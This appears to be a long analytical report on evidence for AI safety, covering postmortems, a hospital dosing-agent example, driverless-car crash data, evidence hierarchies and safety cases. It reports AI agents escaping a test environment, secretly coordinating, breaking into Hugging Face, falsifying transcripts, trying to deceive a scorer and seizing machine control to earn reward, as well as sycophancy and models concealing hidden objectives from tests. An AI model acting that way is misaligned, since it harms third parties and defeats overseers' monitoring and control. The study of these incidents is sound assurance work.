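On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI published its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

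The update had passed OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of questions, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered harm by malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec discourages it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the test and trial results looked good.

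OpenAI thinks that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone combined to cause the sycophancy. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it published no experiment retraining the model without the new reward. The explanation is plausible, but readers have to rely on OpenAI's word, because only OpenAI held the training records and it mentions no outside investigator.

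The account is much stronger on why the review failed, because OpenAI admits, to its own discredit, that managers overruled a warning from their own experts. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, and give more weight to hands-on testing. The hospital's equivalent would be to let an experienced pharmacist's unease delay a new version even when its error rate looks fine.

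### Three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure

In August 2025 users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to overlapping faults in the software that runs the models.

From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A third fault, in a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a chip), sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word.

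The compiler fault shows why investigators need to test their explanation of a failure. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely word sometimes vanished, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they believed they had fixed the root cause and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault, which then began to affect users. This fault came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The engineers never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but they withdrew the new code there as a precaution.

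Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial releases missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its scores hardly changed. Privacy rules also limited when the company's own engineers could read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so they often could not see the failures they were trying to explain. A hospital supplier would face the same problem with patients' records unless the hospital had agreed in advance what investigators may read.

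Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users. In spring 2026, user complaints about Claude Code, the company's programming tool, provided a partial check of these corrections. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the causes were a lower default setting for how long the model thinks, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an instruction to write less. The evaluations again did not reproduce the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments masked the deletion bug, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm its cause.

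These faults were in a product, not the infrastructure, so they do not show that the 2025 corrections failed at their original purpose. But in both years users noticed a decline before the company's tests detected it. Anthropic found the effect of the writing instruction only after removing lines of the instructions one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic also checked one correction against the original failure. When it gave its automated code reviewer the full surrounding code, the reviewer found the deletion bug with the newer Opus 4.7 model but not with Opus 4.6.

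### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI ran it without the filters that normally block hacking. Most of the agents ran on a highly persistent research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They reached the internet through flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages, then used login credentials that others had left exposed online.

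OpenAI's technical report lists many earlier warnings. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in the package service, and by 26 May some agents had reached the internet through it. An internal team noticed both. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic crashed the service, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders rebuilt the service, closed the flaw and allowed the tests to resume on 7 July. The next day agents got back onto the internet by another route.

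Closing one flaw, like replacing the faulty sensor, fixed only part of the problem. The agents still had impossible tasks, a shared service and a habit of looking for ways out. OpenAI reports that the people leading its incident response did not know at the time how significant the agents' messages to one another were. An analyst using CAST would look for this kind of missing feedback. OpenAI also concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed and failed to act on.

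The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was affected. OpenAI discovered its role only after an alert on 19 July about agents attacking its own infrastructure, in an attack that was not part of the events leading to the break-in. On 20 July the companies compared records. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found, and the address of OpenAI's package service appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. OpenAI's role in the break-in is the best-supported finding in the case, because two organisations reached it from separate records. OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on 21 July.

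No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and many of these are probably impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, which is strong evidence that unsolvable tasks contributed to the incident. OpenAI also reviewed millions of records from training and evaluation. In one of the research model's training runs, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent had to set the time on a post, but the interface offered no way to do this. The agent took full control of its machine, changed the time and earned the reward. The evidence about training is weaker than the evidence about the tasks, because the probing could have increased for other reasons.

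OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It is adding separate layers of isolation, wider monitoring of models' written reasoning, and clearer rules about who can halt a test. It also argues that the safeguards in its products would have helped, citing preliminary experiments in which the instructions and software around its released models cut the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it made these comparisons itself, after learning what the agents had done. A fairer check of the monitor would use incidents that its designers had not seen.

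### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

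METR and OpenAI disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Fortune (2026), writing about Hugging Face's postmortem, likewise says they wanted answers from Hugging Face's datasets. METR found that the agents had worked out the answer codes for their tasks within hours, but wrongly believed that a scorer would read their records and disqualify them for getting the codes improperly. In METR's view, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Keeping answers off the internet would help if the agents were stealing them, but not if they already had the answers and wanted to deceive the scorer. METR's account deserves more weight on this point because it gives more detail about the agents' reasoning.

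Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, where they interviewed nine researchers in depth and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. They could not question the research model, because OpenAI had made it inaccessible, and they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample was useful for reconstructing the attack but a poor basis for estimating how many agents took part. For the third visit OpenAI supplied almost all the transcripts of agents that had used the main message board.

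The records were not fully reliable. The agents had experimented with falsifying their own transcripts, and METR estimates that about 7% of them contained some falsified commands. All the falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones that it had missed. Investigators therefore have to consider tampering by the system itself, which is not normally a concern with an aircraft's flight recorder.

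Because the transcripts were too long for people to read in full, the investigators delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. METR found no case of these agents lying, but doubts that it would have noticed.

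Other organisations reported similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Agents also acted on the live internet in tests by AISI, and METR notes that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too. These cases suggest that the Hugging Face incident was not peculiar to one research model.

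### What incident databases can show

Several groups collect incidents so that others can learn from them. The public AI Incident Database relies largely on press reports. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades incidents involving AI agents on two scales: how far an agent knowingly went beyond its user's limits, and what it did to avoid detection.

A single well-documented entry proves that a kind of failure can happen, and several similar entries suggest a common cause. The hospital can turn each relevant entry into a test case. But it cannot use the entries to work out how often failures occur, because a database normally doesn't record how many times people used the system. If one supplier's agents have 12 reported errors in 60 million orders and a competitor's have 3 in 1.5 million, the competitor has fewer reported errors but a reported error rate ten times higher.

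Many incidents never reach a database. Hospital staff may miss an error or blame its effects on the patient's illness. A supplier may keep a failure quiet, and journalists are more likely to report a famous company's mistakes than a small one's. A company that investigates thoroughly and publishes its findings can therefore look worse than one that does neither. Legal duties to report serious incidents and the shared loss data that insurers have proposed could fill some of these gaps.

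The hospital does know how many orders it had in the first year: 500,000. Suppose its staff know of one serious error among them, the antibiotic overdose. The 95% upper bound on the expected number of errors is then about 4.74, so the bound on the rate is 4.74/500,000, or about 0.95 per 100,000 orders, just under the hospital's limit of one.

This assumes that staff noticed every serious error. If they noticed only half, the true rate is twice the rate of known errors, the bound rises to about 1.9 per 100,000, and the record no longer supports the claim. The bound stays within the limit only if staff noticed at least about 95% of serious errors.

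A hospital can estimate what share of errors its staff notice by having pharmacists recheck 10,000 past orders without seeing the staff's error reports. If the pharmacists find 30 minor errors and staff had reported 15 of them, staff noticed about half of the minor errors. Serious errors may be easier to notice because patients get worse, or harder because patients who were already very ill often get worse anyway. Pharmacists and staff may also overlook the same errors, in which case the true share is lower than half. The estimate is rough, but better than the usual unstated assumption that staff notice everything.

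### Near misses and independent investigators

One objection to postmortems is that they come too late. By the time one is written, the woman has already lost some of her hearing. Even people who only need to know whether a tool is working may wait weeks for an explanation. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) complains that Claude Code's quality declined for seven weeks before Anthropic explained why, and argues that users need information during an incident.

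Near-miss reporting is a partial answer. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as an order for an overdose that the dose-limit program blocks or a pharmacist corrects. Near misses are much more common than injuries, and people are usually more willing to discuss them. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The hospital could offer its nurses similar protection. It should also count blocked orders automatically, because a fall in voluntary reports may only mean that people have stopped writing them.

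Reports of near misses help only if someone acts on them. OpenAI had near misses in May and June, and its staff had seen several of them. To address this, OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The hospital could adopt the same default, with pharmacists taking over the agent's orders until someone explains the alert.

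Critics also object that the responsible party usually writes the postmortem. That party chooses which causes to examine and has reasons to prefer those that are easy to correct or reflect badly on someone else. Such accounts can still be useful. OpenAI's admissions that it overruled its testers in 2025 and let a test continue in June 2026 are credible because they are embarrassing. Its claim that its product safeguards would have detected the Hugging Face attack reassures customers, so it needs outside confirmation.

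Outside investigators can examine how a system's behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and whether the developer's corrections were adequate, but the seven questions agreed for the Hugging Face investigation left these out. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR says the agreed period started on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts it saw were from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, although METR states that this removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

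METR took no payment for the work, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. It also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and it admits that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter called for investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access the NTSB has, and for legislation if companies refuse.

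METR proposes that outsiders also examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's corrections would address those causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

The hospital could get some of these benefits without an NTSB for AI. Its contract could require the supplier to keep each retired version of the agent available for replay, give the hospital its own copy of the logs, and let an investigator whom the supplier did not choose publish the findings after removing patients' details.

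## How the four kinds of evidence compare

The hospital's supplier might present a proof that the dose-limit program works, a simulation with no serious errors, a red-team report with no successful attacks and a year with no known injuries. Each result is evidence about something different, so the hospital can't use one in place of another. In the table, a false assurance is a wrong conclusion that someone might draw from a good result.

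| | Specification, with a proof | Simulation | Red team | Postmortem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question answered** | Does the system always obey the stated rule? | How often does it fail in cases like these? | Can someone make it fail, and with how much effort? | Why did this failure happen? |
| **What a clean result permits one to say** | No input in the stated set breaks the rule | The failure rate is probably below a stated limit in the simulated conditions | This team found no failure with this access and effort | Nobody reported a serious failure during this period of use |
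| **Typical false assurance** | "It obeyed the rule, so the patient was safe" | "The real ward works like the simulated one" | "Experts found nothing, so there is nothing to find" | "Nobody reported anything, so nothing happened" |
| **Who controls the result** | Whoever writes the rule | Whoever chooses and grades the cases | Whoever sets the scope, access and budget | Whoever holds the records |
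| **Cost and delay** | Minutes to days of computing for small programs and networks; infeasible for large language models | Expensive to build, cheap to repeat | Days or weeks of expert time; less for automated attacks | Weeks or months, after the harm |
| **How quickly it goes stale** | When the proved component, or the use it was meant for, changes | With every new version or change on the ward | With every new version or new kind of attack | The lesson can last for years; the failure-free record ends with the version |

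A specification produces no result until someone proves or tests that the system meets it, so the first column assumes a proof. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), the quality of such evidence depends partly on whether the model engineers verified matches the system they installed. For example, a proof about the newest version of a dose-limit program doesn't cover a hospital ward that still runs last year's version.

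A postmortem starts from a failure, so it has no clean result. The last column therefore describes the nearest equivalent, a period of use without a reported failure.

The row on control lists who can change a result without falsifying anything. A supplier can make a simulation look better by leaving out software outages, and a hospital can lower its incident count by not looking for errors.

The four kinds of evidence also go out of date for different reasons. If the supplier replaces the language model, the simulation result no longer applies, but the proof about the dose-limit program still holds because that program hasn't changed. If someone publishes a new attack, a clean red-team result can become outdated even though the system is the same. The lesson of the antibiotic overdose will still apply after the present agent is replaced, because laboratories will keep renaming their tests.

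### What one finding should change

In that overdose, the agent used a 40-hour-old kidney result because the laboratory had renamed the newer one. The hospital's missing-data rule allowed this because the old result was within its 48-hour limit. The pharmacists should require the newest result and tell the agent to stop when the record contains a newer laboratory entry it can't identify.

The simulation needs a correction too. If every simulated patient's kidney result had the usual name, its 300,000 clean orders are no evidence of how the agent handles renamed tests. Of the roughly 1,370 orders the hospital places each day, about 27 are for patients with failing kidneys. In the replay, the agent made the error in 8 of 200 runs, or 4%. If other kidney patients' orders carry the same risk, one day with a renamed test would cause about one serious error, a fifth of what the hospital tolerates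 in a year. The testers should add days with renamed tests to the simulation, and the red team should look for other changes outside the agent that could mislead it, such as a laboratory switching units.

A red-team success should prompt changes in the same way. If the team gets a controlled drug ordered by planting a forged referral letter, the specification could require a staff doctor's approval for any controlled drug. The simulation could include genuine letters requesting controlled drugs, to check that the new rule doesn't block legitimate treatment. The hospital should also search last year's controlled-drug orders for any supported only by an outside letter, because someone may already have used the attack.

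When the specification changes, the testers don't always have to run everything again. If they kept the simulated orders and only the definition of a serious error has changed, they can regrade those orders. They need new runs if the agent has new instructions.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars offer a test of the table because developers have specified, simulated, attacked and investigated them for years. The industry's main safety standard, UL 4600, dates from 2020. To meet it, a developer must argue in a safety case that the vehicle is acceptably safe, but the standard doesn't prescribe particular tests or a pass mark. The argument must cover the operational design domain, meaning operating conditions such as road types, speeds and weather.

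When the driverless taxi company Waymo (2023) described its first million miles without a human driver, it also cited studies that reconstructed fatal crashes and tested collision avoidance. In a reconstruction, engineers put the company's software in place of a human driver and see whether the crash still happens. This can show that the software avoids mistakes people make, but it is a poor way to find mistakes that only the software makes, because records of human crashes don't include them.

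The million miles included two collisions serious enough to report to the police. With so few events, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per million miles, so crash counts could not yet show whether the cars were safer than human drivers.

Members of the public have done some of the red teaming. In 2023 activists in San Francisco discovered that they could immobilise a driverless car by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet. The attack cost almost nothing and needed no access to the software. A simulation built from ordinary traffic would probably not have included it.

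#### Crash rates against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company's safety page gives these crash rates per million miles, which include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
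| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from reports that US companies must file with the federal road safety regulator, and human crashes from police records in the same areas. It leaves out freeways and weights the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises its figure for human injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

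The figure for serious injuries is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. Allowing for chance, the true number for that distance could be between about 0.6 and 9, and even nine would be about 85% below the benchmark. The count may rise, because Waymo marks a case as unknown if it can't get the police report in time. Deaths are too rare to compare separately. At the rate RAND used in its mileage calculation, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the whole distance.

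Waymo's earlier studies passed peer review, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, which covers 56.7 million miles. The latest figures apply that method to newer data. Waymo's own employees did the work, so an outside check matters more than another update.

In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers in the same places. Its researchers read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The two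 results share some data, since IIHS had to rely on the mileage that Waymo volunteers.

The results varied by city, so one overall percentage is a poor prediction for a new city. IIHS found a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was 4% above the human rate.

Critics have questioned whether the comparison is fair. Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a careful driver. Half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with limits below 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% for human drivers, and slower crashes injure fewer people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that the cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. The comparison also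 works against Waymo in one way, because the human average includes freeways, where crash rates are typically lower, and Waymo's cars did not use freeways during the study.

These objections don't seem large enough to erase the difference in injury crashes, but they make the exact percentage uncertain. They matter more if the claim is that Waymo's cars are safer than a good driver, rather than safer than the current mix of drivers.

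#### Faults that the crash rates missed

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate, and their findings were published in January 2024. The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to move out of traffic. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but here it was safe only if the software could detect whether someone was under the car. The investigators also examined how Cruise dealt with regulators. Staff had played them a video of the collision without pointing out the dragging, and connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing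 it.

The postmortem explained the fault that the collision had exposed. Cruise's tests before deployment had not led the company to fix it. A crash count would not have revealed it either, because the event counts as one injury crash whether the car stays where it is or drags someone. IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles, but outsiders could not calculate a crash rate because the company's mileage was not public.

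Waymo's school-bus recall involved a rule that was already explicit. Drivers in the United States generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. In autumn 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin recorded Waymo cars driving past stopped buses about 20 times. Waymo updated its software in November, but the school district recorded more violations afterwards. In December the company filed a recall, which for a driverless car usually means a software update.

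The school district, which Waymo didn't control, found this fault with its own cameras. The fault didn't show up in Waymo's crash rates because no child was hit. The violations continued after the November update, so the tests behind it either left out the situations that mattered or gave a misleading result. The violations were near misses of the kind the hospital should count.

In a third case, Waymo suspended its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026 to improve how its cars handled construction sites. According to *Data*, a news report on Waymo's record in Arizona, federal records listed no Waymo incident in Phoenix related to freeway construction, so the local crash data did not show the problem that led the company to stop.

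The crash rates are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do, and the school-bus violations hardly change that conclusion. But the violations show that a fleet with a low injury rate can still break a safety rule repeatedly. Similarly, a hospital could have very few dosing injuries even if its agent regularly failed to alert a doctor, because the patients happened to recover.

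### Whether evidence needs a ranking

Medicine ranks studies by design, so a randomised trial normally counts for more than a single patient's story. In *The Gold in Bias*, Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) propose a similar ranking for AI verification. They developed it to detect bias, such as a hiring program's preference for men, but present it as a first step towards a general model.

Their hierarchy has two scales. Internal validity concerns whether a system's behaviour comes from its intended design, and external validity whether that behaviour holds up in real use. From weakest to strongest, the levels are:

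- **Internal:** scores on a dataset (I1); checks throughout the design process (I2); formal proofs and analysis of the system's structure (I3); and a combination of performance, robustness, bias and uncertainty (I4).
- **External:** simulation (E1); public benchmarks (E2); trials in realistic settings (E3); tests that also examine the system's internals (E4); and continuous monitoring in use, including incident reports (E5).

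A proof about the dose-limit program would be at I3, the simulated ward at E1 and the hospital's incident records at E5. Red teaming appears in neither table. A smaller gap in the proposal is that its text refers to a level I5 that the tables don't define.

Rating evidence on two scales is better than using one, because a proof can be rigorous and still have little bearing on the ward. But the external scale ranks evidence mostly by realism, which is only part of what makes evidence strong. In simulation, the agent placed 300,000 orders without a serious error. In a quarter of real use, it placed 125,000 orders and staff reported no serious error. If staff notice half of such errors, the quarter supports an upper bound of about 4.8 per 100,000 orders. The simulation supports a bound of one per 100,000, provided it resembles the ward closely. The simulation can therefore be stronger evidence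 that serious errors are rare, even though it is at the lowest external level and real use is at the highest. For the claim that a renamed laboratory test can cause an overdose, one well-documented incident is stronger evidence than both.

Others who classify evidence have avoided this problem by not treating their levels as grades of quality. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) arranges evidence in levels, starting with hand-picked demonstrations, and states the strongest claim each level can support. A demonstration supports only the claim that something is feasible in the cases shown. Higher levels are more realistic, but the levels are "not interchangeable", because a large controlled benchmark may compare two systems more precisely than a small deployment can. Yu likewise sorts studies of world models by how directly they examine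 the model, and warns against treating the categories as a quality ranking.

Grading the evidence for each claim separately is more useful than ranking the kinds of evidence. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) does this by adapting GRADE, a system from medicine. The rating starts at High and drops one level, to a minimum of Very Low, for each of four problems: weaknesses in the studies, disagreement between them, a setting too different from the one that matters, and too little data. One claim in the review is that a certain method of checking an agent's workflow detects structural defects in under a second. The evidence for this claim is rated Very Low because it comes from a single study of 18 workflows, although the method is a form of verification, which many hierarchies would place near the top.

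The hospital could grade its own claims this way. If the supplier graded the simulated orders itself and nobody compared the simulator with the ward, the claim about the error rate falls two levels, to Low. Having independent pharmacists grade the orders and running the system in shadow mode for a few weeks could restore one or both levels. The claim that the dose-limit program blocks every order above the table's maximum might still be at High.

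A comparison of evidence needs to record independence separately from rigor, since an outsider can do a weak test and a supplier a rigorous one. *R-BED* (2026) records who produced the evidence on its own scale. It also uses four levels for a safeguard: it exists, someone has reviewed its design, someone has measured it against a threshold fixed in advance, and an independent party has verified the measurement. A team that measures its own safeguard can reach the third level at most. Waymo's data became more convincing after IIHS reached a similar figure for injury crashes, although IIHS studied far fewer miles.

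### Claims about what a model is hiding

Some claims are hard to support with any amount of testing. One is that the hospital's agent has no hidden objective, such as favouring one manufacturer's drugs whenever it judges that nobody is checking.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same record as a model that never had it, so more tests of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

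A clean test result is weaker evidence the more likely the agent is to conceal such an objective. Suppose the hospital initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent has one. If testing would expose the objective 95% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability to about 0.6%. If the agent would always conceal it, the probability stays at 10%. If there is an even chance that an agent with the objective would conceal it perfectly, no amount of clean testing lowers the probability below about 5%.

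Nobody knows how likely a model with a hidden objective is to conceal it during a test. Models can sometimes recognise tests, but the evidence on whether this changes their behaviour is mixed. A clean result is only as reassuring as the assumption that the model concealed nothing, and the test itself can't confirm that assumption. This doesn't mean that hidden objectives are likely.

Seth and Sankarapu restrict their argument to a few high-consequence claims and accept that behavioural evidence is often adequate elsewhere. Their classification follows.

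| Type of claim | Evidence from behaviour | Evidence from model internals |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on bias or on failures of robustness | Sufficient | Not needed |
| Presence of a capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| Absence of a hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| Absence of deception | Insufficient | Needed |

The second row covers only claims that a capability is present, which a single red-team success can prove. If the team fails, the agent may lack the capability or may have held back. Seth and Sankarapu count limits on catastrophic capability among the high-consequence claims that behavioural tests can't establish, so a claim that a capability is absent belongs with the last two rows.

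One review of 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents found none whose claims outside evaluators could all verify with the access they now have, although it checked only four of the 21 against the original texts. It calls assurance fragile when an independent party can't reproduce the check, or when the evidence is of the wrong kind for the claim, though the claim may still be true.

#### Looking inside the model

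Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from the model's internal activity to the voluntary tests that developers already allow before release. The developer first makes a claim that someone can test, in the form "the model reliably does this in that context." Their example is refusing detailed help with making biological weapons. The developer then supplies three results alongside the ordinary refusal rate:

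1. A linear probe of the model's internal activity predicts which requests should trigger the refusal.
2. Activation patching replaces the activity in one part of the network with activity from a different input. If refusals drop sharply, that part probably helps cause them.
3. A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows whether the relevant internal pattern appeared during that training.

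An independent body would set minimum scores in advance. The probe would need an AUROC of at least 0.95, meaning it would score a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one at least 95% of the time. The outside evaluator would repeat the work within a fixed computing budget, on secure hardware that keeps the model's parameters secret, and would publish the outcome even if it could not reproduce the results.

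Some research suggests that a model's internals contain information that its answers don't. Seth and Sankarapu cite Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), whose probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In another experiment, teams with interpretability tools (methods for examining a model's internals) did better than a team with less access at finding an objective that researchers had hidden in a model.

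In both cases the researchers knew what they were looking for, or at least that there was something to find, but the hospital would not. False alarms would also be a burden. If one in 10,000 of the agent's 500,000 yearly orders were deceptive, a probe with the lower accuracy would catch about 47 of the 50 deceptive ones but also flag some 5,000 honest ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

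Model size also limits these methods. Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and smaller patching experiments feasible now on secure hardware for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For models above about 400 billion, full patching is still only a goal, and comparing a model before and after training requires a version that developers are reluctant to share. Networks also store more concepts than they have units, so one unit can respond to unrelated things, and a probe may detect something that merely accompanies deception.

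Seth and Sankarapu consider the most serious objection to be that their proposal could replace one fragile assurance with another that looks more scientific. A developer could train a model to produce a pattern that satisfies the probe but does not control what the model does. They reply that three different methods are harder to fool than one, and that if the pilot fails, governments should demand narrower claims instead of accepting weaker evidence.

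The reply is reasonable, but it leaves a gap in the pilot. Evaluators can define and test reliable refusal because it is a positive behaviour, whereas "no hidden objective" covers every objective the model might have. A probe for one known kind of deception can also miss an unknown kind, so if it detects nothing, that is another clean result with an unknown miss rate. Evidence from internals can make concealment less plausible, but it can't currently rule it out in general either.

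Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their position if evaluators began routinely catching hidden objectives without such evidence, or if pilots showed that the internal methods were no better than well-designed behavioural tests at telling sound models from sophisticated misaligned ones.

Another approach, which researchers call AI control, limits what a model can do whatever its objectives are. Seth and Sankarapu see this as complementary, because it supports a claim about the safeguards rather than the model. It is the more practical option for the hospital. The dose-limit program blocks an overdose whether the agent made a mistake or intended it. The program would not stop an agent from steering patients towards one manufacturer's drugs at permitted doses, but the hospital could look for that by comparing the brands the agent chooses with those its pharmacists choose for similar patients.

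## Safety cases: combining the evidence into one argument

The hospital has four kinds of evidence about its agent and must decide whether to let the agent place orders on the adult wards. A safety case connects the evidence to that decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

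A safety case divides a top claim into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. The argument explains why the evidence supports the smaller claims and why those claims together are enough to establish the top claim. An assumption is a statement the case relies on without proof, such as that the drug table is correct. A defeater is a specific reason why a step might be wrong, such as "The pharmacy last updated the table in March, and two limits have changed since." A general doubt like "We may have overlooked something" doesn't count as a defeater, because nobody can investigate it.

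The writers must also decide what counts as part of the system. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that too narrow a boundary leaves some of the risks they are responsible for unaddressed, while too wide a boundary makes them answer for risks they can't control. Bloomfield and Rushby blame narrow boundaries for many failures in which every component worked as required. If the hospital's case covered only the agent and the dose-limit program, nobody would have to show that news of laboratory changes reaches the team running the agent, and a failure to pass on such news led to the antibiotic overdose.

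### A short case for the hospital

The hospital's top claim is that version 3.2 of the agent is safe enough for the adult wards, with the current drug list and ordering software. Since the sepsis case, the hospital has counted a dangerous delay as a serious error, even when the agent places no order. It therefore measures errors per case instead of per order placed, where a case is any occasion when a patient needs a drug order. The limit is still one serious error per 100,000.

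| Claim | Main evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The requirements cover the serious ways in which dosing can harm these patients | Hazard analysis with ward staff; postmortems | The hospital knows about its serious incidents | The rules allow a fatal delay in treating sepsis |
| 2. No order above the drug table's maximum reaches the pharmacy | Proof about the dose-limit program | The table and patient data are correct, and every order passes through the program | The program reads an outdated kidney result |
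| 3. Ordinary use causes at most one serious error per 100,000 cases | 300,000 simulated cases without one; shadow mode | The simulation resembles the wards | No simulated kidney test has a new name |
| 4. An outsider can't easily obtain a dangerous order | Red-team report, with a retest after repairs | Real attackers have no more access or time than the team had | Someone publishes a new attack |
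| 5. Staff would notice a rise in errors and stop the agent | Near-miss counts; pharmacists' rechecks | Staff have time to read alerts | Rechecks show that staff notice only half of the errors |

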